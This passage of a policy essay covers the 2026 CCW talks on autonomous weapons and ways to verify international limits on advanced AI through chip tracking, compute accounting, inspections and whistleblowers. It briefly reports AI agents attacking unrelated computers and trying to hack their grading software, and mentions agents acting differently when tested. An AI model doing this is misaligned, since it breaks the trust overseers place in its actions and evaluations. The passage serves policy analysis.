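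China has said little. In a short statement in September, it supported developing rules within the CCW and a next step acceptable to everyone, which committed it to neither side. On 29 October it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on a resolution urging the CCW's members to begin negotiations. The General Assembly decides by majority, so the resolution passed, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, even though the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it.

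The larger European powers favoured progress without insisting on a treaty. France told the preparatory meeting that the group could start negotiating an instrument, but offered to accept other wording. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal force. Britain emphasised broad support and expert advice. Switzerland, which presided over the November conference, wanted a binding agreement but would accept one that combined binding and non-binding parts.

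Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. On 13 November they proposed negotiating a protocol within a year and settling the remaining disagreements during the talks. Panama had already questioned whether the expert group was worth keeping if it only repeated ten years of discussion, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. It complained that the September report largely restated general principles of the laws of war and contained no agreement on specific bans. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates the result, because the count includes states that were merely open to negotiating such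 an instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The 163 votes in New York are even weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since a state can vote to negotiate an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about whether observer organisations could speak. The convention's members had long allowed them to, including the European Union, but diplomats had expected Russia to object. Løvold (2026) had warned in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that arguing over whether and when the EU could speak might delay the main debate by a day or more. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day. The members never adopted an agenda or rules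 of procedure.

They did discuss autonomous weapons, and had several proposals before them. The table, based on figures from 日本時事新聞, compares these with the final decision.

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
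| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On Friday 20 November, the last scheduled day, the talks went into overtime. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named Russia among the countries that were stalling. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of that night. The bargaining took place behind closed doors, so Løvold, who supports a treaty, relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

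Earlier in the week, according to Løvold, a clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority made concessions in stages, moving from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m., the draft text was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The official final document does not record who objected to what.

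The decision gives the expert group two years to draft an instrument by consensus. The group will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states follow it and whether the law needs developing. It will then recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will hold its first session from 1 to 5 March 2027 and report in 2028. The members also endorsed the September report and created one permanent staff post to handle the extra work.

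Switzerland called this a "significant step forward", and the group must now write an instrument instead of listing possible elements for one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Its criticism seems more justified than Switzerland's praise, because the group must also agree by consensus on what to recommend about the instrument's legal force. The United States or Russia can therefore block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

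### Is a treaty worth having if nobody can check it?

Critics of an unverified treaty argue that it would restrain only the states that chose to obey it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret programme, and an autonomous mode is easier to hide than an anthrax factory. An army that gave up autonomy would lose more drones to jamming than an enemy that secretly kept it.

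Singapore raised a different objection in September. It also hopes for binding rules, but thinks a treaty could hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. Inspections would not solve this problem, and might make those states even less willing to join. 日本時事新聞 makes a similar point about Japan, which could be bound by a protocol while Russia, China and North Korea were not.

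New Zealand argued at the same meeting that a binding agreement would set common standards, strengthen compliance with the laws of war and provide a lasting framework. Much of this effect would come from military lawyers, courts and legislators in the states that joined, who could enforce rules that foreign inspectors could not. A treaty would also benefit suppliers. If the United States ever joined one that required human control, for example, the clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would restrict much more than it does now, because the clause depends on existing rules.

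Investigators can already show from wreckage that a drone had no means of receiving orders, but using such a drone is not in itself illegal. If a treaty set a clear rule, the same wreckage could be evidence of a violation, and other governments would have grounds to demand an explanation or stop selling parts.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies had used it. The protocol now has 111 parties, though it has no inspectors. But few armies had much use for blinding lasers, while both sides in Ukraine already rely on drones and have strong reasons to make them more autonomous. The protocol shows that states can keep an unverified ban when they give up little by doing so, so the value of such a treaty depends heavily on which rules it contains.

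An army would lose little by obeying a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot predict, because such weapons also endanger its own soldiers. States could adopt the ban without much fear that others would cheat, although they might disagree about how predictable a weapon must be. An army would give up far more by obeying a rule that a person must order every attack, so that rule would depend much more on verification.

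The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people falls somewhere in between. It would still let an autonomous drone attack tanks and radars, which are among the most valuable targets, but an army would have to give up using such drones against infantry. Outsiders could sometimes detect a violation from who was hit and what the drone's software could recognise, but often they could not, because drones aimed at objects also kill people. In Zaporizhzhia the drone killed three people at a petrol station, and the station may have been the target.

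## Proposals to verify agreements on advanced AI

The Geneva talks are about weapons, but governments could also agree to limit the most capable AI models, whatever their use. Such a limit would in one respect be easier to verify than a rule about drones, because developers train these models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. But those data centres hold secrets that companies and armed forces want to protect.

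### Why governments might want to slow down

The most capable AI models could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction, and developers could lose control of the models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that if only one state restricted its AI development, it could fall behind its rivals and still suffer from their mistakes. It would therefore want evidence that they were restricting theirs too.

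In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow down, for two reasons. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

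A rival government might doubt the motive for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also keeps American export controls, which limit China's access to chips. China would be agreeing under this plan to slow down while it was behind.

Military secrecy also makes agreements on advanced AI harder to verify. A data centre can use the same chips to train a commercial chatbot one month and a model for analysing spy satellite images the next. Inspectors who check the commercial work could learn how much computing power the armed forces use, and perhaps what they use it for.

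The strongest models may also never reach the public. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders know about these models because Anthropic chose to reveal them. A government with a secret model would have no commercial reason to reveal it, and a rival that tested only public products would underestimate what that government had.

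### Counting chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declared computing was what the state claims, and that the state has no undeclared computing large enough to break the agreement. Their proposals cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they would not affect most businesses and universities.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose looking for undeclared computing by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

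States would first declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. This needs no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could check each chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, but a state that extracted the key could have another computer reply in the chip's place.

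A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Some strategists expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Fujimoto and Benz liken this to nuclear deterrence. A state that feared sabotage would hesitate to tell a rival where its chips were. Chips that reported only a general location would reduce the problem, but without exact locations inspectors could not count them by hand.

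### Checking what the chips did

The number of chips shows what a state could train, not what it did train. The amount of computing in a training run is

$$C = Nrt$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each performs per second, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of this in practice, a data centre with 30,000 of these chips could perform about $3.8\times10^{26}$ operations in a year.

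Compute accounting is a way to verify limits on AI training without watching every chip all the time. If an agreement banned training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, inspectors would need to establish what the chips were doing for about 74 percent of the year, because the remaining 26 percent would be too little for a forbidden run. The method works only if inspectors add up the unexplained time at all of a state's data centres, since a cheat could use a little at each.

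To account for a training run, the developer would keep the program, the data and regular snapshots of the unfinished model. Inspectors would pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the calculations from the first and check whether they produced the second. This record contains almost everything a rival would want to steal, so the inspectors would have to use computers that both sides trusted not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A state could also design data or code to pass the test while hiding the purpose of the run.

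Baker and colleagues suggest several devices that could support the records:

- Security features inside the chips could log what each chip did. This would give the fullest picture, but a state would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed, and it might have to replace many older ones.
- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing chips.
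- Meters could measure electricity use. If a state claimed that a run took three months when it had needed only two, the meters might help to reveal the spare month.

None of these devices is ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could bypass all of them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think one design, a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip, might take less than two years to develop and test.

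Another proposal is to limit what a data centre can do, so that inspectors have less to check. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128 and connect the groups only by very slow links. The groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. A state might evade the limit by finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

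### Inspectors and insiders

In autumn 2026 Anthropic allowed a form of outside inspection. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence.

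This is managed access, as in chemical weapons inspections, and it seems to have worked because both sides wanted it to. It is a weak guide to inspections between rivals because Anthropic invited METR, and readers had to trust METR's judgment. China would be unlikely to trust American evaluators' judgment of an American company. If a friendly evaluator could not publish most of its best evidence, a rival's inspectors would probably see even less.

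Amodei proposes that every leading developer host evaluators permanently, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Companies may be moving in this direction. On 30 September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord gives foreign governments no way to check the firms.

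Verification through interviews and whistleblowers needs little technology. Inspectors could question engineers separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse lie detectors if the devices improved. A whistleblower scheme would let staff report violations confidentially to an agreed body. Baker and colleagues would restrict reports to violations of the agreement, so that employees could not use the scheme to pass on other secrets.

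The chance that somebody reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 63 percent with 100 people and 18 percent with 20. A state would try to keep the number low by choosing loyal staff and telling each person only part of the plan, as General Groves did in the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat did with its new scientists. AI could make this easier, because a project needs fewer people if AI agents do most of the research.

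Classification is another obstacle, because an engineer who revealed a secret military project to foreigners would normally be committing a serious crime. The agreement would have to oblige each state to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws, and the engineer would have to trust the state to keep its word. Vladimir Pasechnik reported on Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, only after he had reached France.

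The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it could detect | What it exposes | Readiness | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Undeclared capacity | Size and location of data centres | Counting could start now; location signals need more secure chips | Smuggle chips or omit some from the first declaration |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | Work that differs from the declaration | Patterns of use, and secret code if the device leaks | Years of development for most | Tamper with devices or disguise the work |
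| Records of training runs | False claims about how a model was trained | Code, data and the model, unless trusted computers protect them | Needs trusted computers and better tests | Forge records that pass a partial check |
| Inspections | Missing chips, altered wiring, unexplained equipment | Whatever inspectors see, including classified work | Could start now | Clean up, delay visits or use another site |
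| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | What staff let slip | Could start now | Rehearse staff or keep them ignorant |
| Whistleblower schemes | Almost any violation that staff recognise | Little, if reports stay narrow and confidential | Could start soon | Use a small, loyal team and threaten informers |

The methods that could start soonest depend on people, and nobody can say in advance how reliable these methods will be. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining several methods, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. States can also use their own spies without permission. But a government that learned of a violation from a spy might be unable to prove it to others without exposing the source.

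### What a limit of 10²⁶ operations would miss

Laws and proposals often use training compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. Inspectors can estimate compute without seeing the model, and until recently only enormous training runs produced the strongest models. California's law on advanced AI sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and China's draft export controls use the same threshold.

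On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world at release. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, and that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

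According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, argued that a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs could miss some powerful models, and that relying on it had left the OpenAI incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

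A lower threshold is harder to enforce. The table shows how long a training run would take on H100 chips, again at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| Number of chips | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days |
| 5,000 | 579 days | 58 days |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |

Inspectors could largely ignore a site with 1,000 chips if the limit were $10^{26}$, but that site could exceed a limit of $10^{25}$ in less than a year. The lower limit would also require inspectors to account for more than 97 percent of the chips' time at the data centre with 30,000 chips, up from 74 percent. The instruments would need to be much more accurate, and monitoring would extend to many more ordinary businesses.

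In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored groups of chips might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they weren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models did not mean all of them. He reasoned that if Anthropic's model Fable 5.0 had needed $3\times10^{26}$ operations, a developer using newer methods would still need about $10^{26}$ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

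If Nesov is right, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would still cover the strongest models, but not for long. If developers' methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{25}$ in just over two years. A treaty with a fixed threshold would go out of date in less time than diplomats usually take to negotiate one. Its members would need a way to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would require more intrusive inspections.

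The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders could estimate compute without inspections. Specialists made the estimates by studying a company that sells its models to the public. A state trying to estimate the compute behind a rival's secret military model would know less, and could easily overestimate it, as the Americans overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on compute should therefore be one of several tests, as it is in China's draft.

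Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss falls with better methods as well as with more computing. But Kaplan notes that it does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so they could not check a model they did not know about.

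### Classified computing and small models

Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that their methods could check. An agreement might forbid training very large models to command weapons. Inspectors could use chip counts and electricity meters to estimate how much computing was done, but not to tell whether a model was for war. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as counting the neutrons from a warhead. Researchers have no comparable instrument for finding harmful behaviour in an AI model.

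States might accept monitoring more readily if each could keep a fixed number of unmonitored chips for classified work. The number would have to be small, because about 7,900 H100s could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in a year, and about 790 could complete one of $10^{25}$. Faster chips would reduce both numbers. Armed forces that already use large models for intelligence and targeting would probably find either allowance too small. An unmonitored site would also be the obvious place to hide a violation.

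Compute limits would make no difference to many autonomous weapons. Suppose an army trains software to recognise vehicles, using 118,000 pictures and going through the whole set 300 times. If processing one picture takes $10^{11}$ operations and learning from it takes three times as many, the training takes about $10^{19}$ operations, ten million times less than $10^{26}$. A single H100 could finish in under eight hours, so inspectors could not find the run by watching data centres.

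Monitoring compute is therefore more relevant to large models at headquarters, which can combine intelligence and propose targets across a whole war. Even for these models, monitoring works best before training is finished, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and an army can copy a finished model onto computers that inspectors have never seen. An agreement on weapons would still need something like the attack records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

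### Which secrets rivals could share

If inspectors can see only part of what a rival is doing, governments might reduce the danger further by voluntarily sharing some information. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what AI developers could safely reveal, and treated openness about capabilities, methods, goals and safety as separate choices with different effects.

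Openness about methods means publishing code and scientific results. It spreads the benefits of AI and lets more people check the work, but it also helps those who are behind to catch up. Bostrom worried that the leaders would then be so close together that none could take a time-consuming precaution without falling behind. Safety can therefore be a reason for military secrecy about methods, although officials may also use it as an excuse to hide much else.

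Openness about capabilities means revealing what a system can do. It lets other countries prepare, and it can end a false alarm like the missile gap. It can also show rivals that the race is close, which in some models of such races makes them less careful. Bostrom was unsure whether its overall effect would be good. Developers can reveal capabilities without explaining how they built a system, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done to some extent with unreleased models.

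Bostrom viewed openness about goals and safety more favourably. A developer that explains what it wants to do with powerful AI gives others a chance to object and a standard to judge it by. But a government can easily state peaceful goals, and both the Soviet Union and the United States did so while building weapons. If a developer shares its safety methods, a rival's engineers can try them for themselves and need not rely on a promise.

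### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice about the locks on its nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visiting bases in Europe saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. Scientists at the weapons laboratories developed a lock, later called a permissive action link, that kept a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in June 1962.

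The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to take similar ones. He disclosed the idea of the lock but not the wiring or the codes. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks.

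The United States was less willing to share the technology with Pakistan. After the September 2001 attacks, it spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, The New York Times reported in 2007. It supplied equipment and training but decided against sharing the locks. By then the American versions were deep inside the warhead, and explaining them could have revealed how the warhead worked. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

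Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared cases like these in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Ding argues that the complexity of the technology helps explain when states share it. A government can pass on a simple safety measure as a general idea, which the other side's engineers develop themselves. A complex measure depends on practical knowledge that engineers can pass on only by working together for a long time. Such collaboration requires trust and gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets.

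Sharing a lock also does not guarantee that its owner will use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had once set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this, and other governments had no way to check.

### Sharing tests and accident reports

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI safety and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they also plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. As of mid-November, they had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'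 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Governments following Ding's argument would start by sharing test methods that can be explained in a few pages. One government could advise the other to check whether an AI agent behaves differently when it seems to detect a test, or to keep an agent's grading software where the agent cannot reach it. Neither piece of advice reveals how anyone trains a model. Methods that look for hidden goals inside a model would be harder to share, because experts may need to study a particular model together. Some tests contain dangerous information. A good set of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps matter most, so the two governments might share the test's design but not its questions.

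Accident reports can reveal what a state's systems do and where they fail. A report could leave out most of this and still be useful if it described the failure, the conditions that caused it and the repair, without naming the weapon, the place or the model. The state could repair the fault before sending the report, so that an enemy could not exploit it. But a warning about an AI agent spreading through the internet would have to go out at once, whatever it revealed.

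A government might also send false reports, or none. The other side could test for itself any advice about a method, but it could not easily confirm that an accident had happened, and it would find it even harder to show that a rival had hidden one. The Soviet government blamed the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat for 13 years, and a telephone line to Washington would probably not have led it to admit the real cause.

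Sharing safety knowledge can also speed up deployment. The locks made American weapons in Europe safer, but they also addressed a strong objection to keeping the weapons there, and by the early 1970s there were about 7,000 of them. Similarly, AI researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and this made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions.

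Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, each with a 2 percent chance of attacking the wrong target in a year. The army can expect 20 such attacks a year. If a rival's advice halves the risk and the army then feels confident enough to field 3,000 drones, it can expect 30, so more people die by mistake even though each drone is safer.

The objection is stronger for safety fixes than for tests and accident reports. A technique that stops software from confusing buses with tanks removes a reason to delay fielding a weapon, while a test that reveals the confusion, or a report of an accident it caused, gives commanders a reason to wait until engineers fix it. Governments that worry about speeding up a rival could therefore share tests and accident reports first, and hold back fixes until the rival has fielded the weapon anyway.
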